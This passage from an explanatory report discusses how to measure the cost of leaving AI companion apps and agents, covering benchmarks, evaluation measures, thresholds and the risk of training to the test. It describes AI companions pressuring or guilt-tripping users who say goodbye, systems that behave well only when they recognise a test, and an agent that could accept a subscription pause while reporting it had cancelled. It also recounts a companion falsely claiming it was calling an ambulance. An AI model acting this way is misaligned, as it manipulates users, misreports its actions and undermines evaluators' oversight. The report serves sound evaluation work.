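| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
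| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |

Among the unsafe conversations with seven exchanges, 84% became unsafe only after the companion's first reply. Evaluators who said only hello and goodbye would therefore miss most of the problems this benchmark found.

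The table is a poor measure of how easily users can leave. Leaving is one of eight behaviours in the control category, so if the researchers spread the 100 situations evenly, only about 12 concern it. A companion that obstructed one in five attempts to leave would still have a 7% chance of passing all 12 (0.8¹²).

One of the published conversations shows two further limits of the test. The companion plays a bartender, and the user tells him to close the tab and not to talk him into staying, which practically gives away what is being tested. The bartender lets him go at once, but the conversation has a fixed length, so the user keeps announcing his departure for another four messages and accusing the bartender of planning to stop him. Because of that fixed length, the test can't measure how long it takes to leave, though it can detect coercion.

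### What developers test

Since October 2025, OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance by measuring how often ChatGPT avoids replies that break its policies on unhealthy dependence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trained it not to engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships, and ChatGPT encourages these users to take breaks during long sessions. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s. The test consists of difficult cases, so OpenAI warns against treating the scores as rates in everyday use.

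Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic has also published work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is relevant to exit because a sycophantic companion will readily agree with a user who is looking for reasons to stay.

The card also describes a test of how well the model could run an influence campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish strong models and because the targets were simulated people.

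Rules against fostering dependence address one cause of difficult exits. A developer could separately check whether users can stop, using data it already has. OpenAI describes combining evaluations, real conversations and user research to find out where risks emerge, and the same combination would suit a test of how easily users can stop.

### Choosing the exit, the comparison and the signal

Evaluators first have to decide what the user is leaving. Ending a conversation, cancelling a subscription, giving up a relationship, dropping a belief and taking back delegated work each need a separate test and result. If evaluators averaged the results, a company whose chatbot manipulates users when they say goodbye could still score well by making cancellation easy.

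Next, evaluators need something to compare the system with, because people take a few seconds to leave any conversation, and friends sometimes ask a last question. The best comparison is the same companion with one thing changed, for instance a version that has the same character and memories but answers every goodbye with a short farewell. A developer could build this in an afternoon. Outside evaluators may have to use a rival product instead, or judge each obstacle to leaving by whether a caring provider would have kept it.

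Evaluators should vary how strongly the user signals a wish to leave. The user might hint that it is getting late, say a plain goodbye or ask the companion to stop. Evaluators should write these messages in advance and not ask the companion to hold back objections. They should also send them at unusual moments, such as halfway through a story or just after the companion has asked something personal, because a companion that behaves well at bedtime may behave differently when it has a reason to continue.

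Some users leave without announcing it, so evaluators can close the app mid-conversation and record every notification over the following week. They should also tell the companion that they are thinking of cancelling, since many people would probably mention it before opening the settings.

### Five measures

No single number captures the cost of leaving, but the following five cover most of it:

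| Measure | How evaluators would take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra messages and time | Count from the first clear goodbye until the user has gone | Includes talk that she enjoys |
| Pressure in replies | Judges label each reply to a goodbye | Misses pressure before the goodbye |
| Pause, deletion and export | Ask users to do each one, then check that it worked | Ignores attachment |
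| Payment to stop for a week | Offer money at a randomly chosen price | Includes real benefits |
| Choice after a break | Stop the service for an agreed time and see who signs up again | The most attached users may refuse to take part |

The first measure requires human participants, because only people have to leave a conversation for things like sleep. People varied widely in the farewell experiment, so evaluators should report the full distribution of times as well as the average.

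For the second measure, independent judges should label the system's replies using a written list of tactics, because asking users whether they felt pressured isn't enough. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, to 34 people. The participants readily noticed violations of strong norms, such as a chatbot posing as an authority, but often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting.

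Automated detectors can help, but they raise many false alarms. The detector trained for *CompanionSafe* wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples in its test set. If a companion pressured users in 100 of 10,000 goodbyes and the detector caught every case, it would also wrongly flag about 2,700 other goodbyes. People would have to read all 2,800 or so flagged replies, though that is still less work than reading 10,000.

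The controls for pausing, deleting and exporting are easier to check, if evaluators look at the outcome and not just the confirmation screen. After a deletion, they can start a new conversation and ask about something they told the companion earlier. After a pause, they can check for a week whether it messages them. They can also load an exported file into another service and count how many of, say, 50 planted facts transferred.

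The payment measure works like the experiment in which students named a price for giving up TikTok or Instagram. That price reflects both the product's value to the user and the obstacles to leaving. Evaluators could separate the two by randomly varying the terms users are offered. Suppose users ask for an average of $30 to stop using an app for a week under its usual terms, but only $18 if the app promises to keep their history safe and not to contact them. The terms account for the $12 difference. The remaining $18 could reflect either benefit from the app or dependence on it.

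To tell these apart, evaluators should also ask people how much they enjoy the companion. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 3,500 people used AI systems that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. People wanted more AI companionship even as they liked it less. If the price of stopping rises while enjoyment falls, the price probably doesn't measure a benefit.

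Letting users choose whether to return after a break works better for measuring exit costs in ongoing relationships than in single conversations. This test should come after any others, because a user who has just spent a month without her AI companion is no longer typical of users who have never stopped.

### Setting the threshold

Evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as failing. Using an absolute score as the limit is risky because judges can disagree. When Singh and colleagues had two models judge the same conversations, one gave 52% of the replies a score of 0 and the other gave only 9% a 0. In ordinary conversations, where the simulated user showed no attachment, the first judge's average score was 0.29 and the second's was 1.21. With a limit of 1, whether these harmless conversations passed would have depended on the judge.

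The two judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but they disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether a user's attachment made a given chatbot behave worse. A ranking is therefore more reliable than a score, though even the top-ranked chatbot may be bad.

Narrow yes-or-no questions seem to work better than scales. In *CompanionSafe*, the judge decided only whether a particular behaviour had occurred, and its agreement with human readers was 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. Evaluators could similarly ask whether a reply blamed the user for leaving or raised a new topic after the user had said goodbye.

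The threshold should also depend on how serious the behaviour is. A companion that asks "Leaving already?" after 2% of goodbyes is a nuisance, but one that threatens to hurt itself that often should fail. Rare behaviour takes many trials to rule out. If a companion pressures users after 1% of goodbyes, evaluators who try 300 goodbyes still have about a 5% chance of seeing no pressure (0.99³⁰⁰). On an app whose users say a million goodbyes a night, that 1% is 10,000 goodbyes.

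Evaluators could require that people take no more than, say, 10 seconds longer to leave the companion than to leave the comparison version. They should also apply this limit separately to isolated or distressed users.

### Agents that are hard to replace

Exit costs need different measures when an assistant acts for its user. Suppose an assistant has spent a year answering a user's email, paying her bills and arranging her appointments. She rarely says goodbye to it, and it never begs her to stay, but replacing it would be hard because nobody else knows what it has been doing.

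Evaluators can start by telling the assistant to stop in the middle of a task and checking that everything it has started stops too, including any other programs. To test the handover, they can plant 20 standing commitments before the trial, such as a rent payment and a promise to call a plumber in March. When the user leaves, they ask the assistant for notes for its successor and count how many of the 20 appear. If the notes cover 19 when the successor is another product of the same company but only 11 when it is a rival's, the company should explain the difference.

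The last step is to measure how much work the user faces after she stops using the assistant. Suppose her paperwork took three hours a week before she had it. In the first week without it, similar users need seven hours if they have no notes and four and a half if they have complete ones. The missing notes then add two and a half hours, which a caring provider would have spared her. The other hour and a half of extra work may come from lost practice or from commitments she took on because she had help. Evaluators should repeat the measurement after a month, since some of the loss may fade.

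People may also have an agent leave a service for them, such as by cancelling a subscription. According to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for a single dark pattern in 51% to 66% of runs. In about a third of all runs, they fell for the pattern but still completed the task. Newer models may do better, but evaluators who use agents as cheap testers should check the account afterwards, because an agent could accept a three-month pause and report that it had cancelled.

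### What a flag or a pass would mean

Suppose evaluators apply such a test to 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are manipulative. The test flags 80% of the manipulative ones, which is 160, and 20% of the 800 benign ones, which is also 160. A flagged system therefore has a 50% chance of being manipulative. Of the 680 systems that pass, 40 are manipulative, or about 6%.

A flag alone is too weak to justify a fine, but it is a good reason to look more closely. Suppose the evaluators put the 320 flagged systems through a long trial with real users, which catches 80% of the manipulative systems and wrongly flags 10% of the benign ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, 128 manipulative and 16 benign systems fail both, so a system that fails both has an 89% chance of being manipulative. But requiring a system to fail both tests misses 72 of the 200 manipulative systems, 40 in the first round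 and 32 in the second.

These figures assume that companies ignore the test. The next table shows what happens if they adapt to it:

| Manipulative systems flagged | Benign systems flagged | Chance that a flagged system is manipulative | Chance that a passing system is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
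| 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

When half of the manipulative systems that used to fail learn to pass, a pass becomes much weaker evidence that a system is not manipulative. When the test flags manipulative and non-manipulative systems equally often, it provides no information, and the estimated chance that a system is manipulative stays at 20% whatever the result. In the fourth row, a pass is slightly suspicious, because manipulative systems have adapted more to the test than other systems have.

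The last row shows a more hopeful case. Benign companies can also respond to a test, and many of their obstacles come from neglect and are easy to fix. If they remove these obstacles faster than manipulators learn to hide, a flag becomes stronger evidence than it was at first, although a pass is still weaker evidence than it was.

### Training to the test

Developers will train their models on any test that matters, and some researchers want them to. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on DarkBench to remove the dark patterns it detects. Whether such training is a problem depends on how a system learns to pass the test.

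If a company passes the test by removing guilt trips from its AI companion's farewells, the test becomes somewhat less useful for detecting manipulation, because the companion may still mislead users in other ways. But requiring companies to pass has helped users, because obstacles to leaving are themselves harmful. A test that measured only a symptom of manipulation would lack this advantage.

A system might instead learn to recognise the test and behave well only during it. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show. Evaluators can make recognition harder by using ordinary accounts and examining replies that real users have agreed to share. If the companion pressures users to stay in 0.1% of goodbyes in the test but 8% in real conversations, the test no longer measures how it treats real users.

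If evaluators measure only how a companion app responds to a goodbye, the app could still pressure users at other times. It might answer every goodnight politely after spending the evening telling its user how much it dreads being alone, or send her a notification five minutes after she leaves. Evaluators can catch some of this by recording total use over a week and everything the app sends.

Keeping part of a test secret helps too. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but held back 229 longer conversations. Four of the models they tested came out in September, months after the messages were published. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the two lowest violation rates on both the public messages and the secret conversations, so their progress doesn't seem to come from memorising the published ones.

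The secret part has to resemble the public part, though, or the comparison is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on the public messages and 11th on the secret conversations. Its rank fell because the secret conversations were longer and posed a different challenge, in which it flattered users more and talked more like a person. It couldn't have been trained to the test, since it came out before the messages were public. A better check would split one set of goodbyes at random, publish half and compare the results on the two halves.

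### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these benchmarks use simulated users because they are cheap and put no real people at risk, but the results depend on which model plays the user. *CompanionSafe* tried four models in that role, and the overall share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5% to 19%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user, GPT-5.6 Luna looked safer than Gemini, failing 3% of conversations while Gemini failed 7%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the user, the two were about equal. Each of these figures comes from only about 130 conversations, so chance may explain part of the change, but evaluators should still use more than one simulated user.

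Evaluators should use simulated users to count the replies in which an AI companion pressures someone who is leaving, and to find the worst of those replies. They should measure time spent, payments and distress in studies with people, because a simulated user can't lose sleep and stays or leaves as instructed. A companion that threatens simulated users can fail the evaluation without a human trial, since there is no good reason to test how real users would react.

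### Costs that build up over months

These benchmarks are too short to show exit costs that grow with use. Singh and colleagues stopped at 12 exchanges and point out that in documented cases of harm, people had often talked to a chatbot daily for months. They expect their results to understate how far models will go.

Evaluators can study part of this without waiting a year. Huang and colleagues gave each model a real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the next reply. Evaluators could do the same with a year of messages from a consenting user, followed by a goodbye. They could cut the history off after a day, a month and a year to see whether the companion's replies become more possessive as it learns more about the user. They should use the companion's own history where possible, because a model given another model's clingy messages may continue in the same style.

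This would not show how the user herself changes, which only a long trial can show. In the AI Security Institute's month-long study, people grew most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately. Evaluators who took the shortcut of ranking companions by how affectionate they sounded would have misjudged which were hardest to leave.

A company can measure the damage done by manipulative goodbyes by removing them for a randomly chosen half of its existing users. It would be wrong to expose people to them for a year just to measure the damage. Suppose new users in both halves ask for $5 to stop using the system for a week. After a year, those with the old goodbyes ask for $30 and those with the new ones ask for $20. The old goodbyes then account for $10 of the $25 increase. The company would also have to count the users who left during the year, because comparing only those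 who stayed would omit the people who found it easiest to leave.

### Friction that protects

Some delays, such as the crisis-line screen, protect users. In one *CompanionSafe* conversation, the user orders the companion to stop replying but also mentions chest pain and trouble breathing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the companion, replies anyway to tell her to call an ambulance. A simple count would record this as ignoring a request to stop, though few people would want the companion to have stayed silent.

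Evaluators can handle such cases by recording where a reply directs the user. The coding scheme in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicide, has separate labels for pressing the user to contact someone else and for offering to continue the conversation. It also treats the user's refusal to seek help as lasting for the rest of the conversation, so that coders can see whether the chatbot keeps pressing. If evaluators applied these labels to goodbyes, the first would usually count in a companion's favour and the second against it. A reply can receive both labels, such as one that gives the number of a crisis line and then asks the user to stay and talk.

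An exemption for emergencies is easy to abuse, so evaluators should check how often a company uses it and what the messages say. If 1% of goodbyes come from users who show signs of danger but the app delays 30% of all goodbyes with a safety message, most of those delays have another purpose. In the conversation about chest pain, the companion's last message said that it was calling the emergency services itself, which a model that only writes text could not do. The judge still passed the conversation, because its task was to look for verbal abuse. A real user who believed that message might have waited for an ambulance instead of calling one herself.
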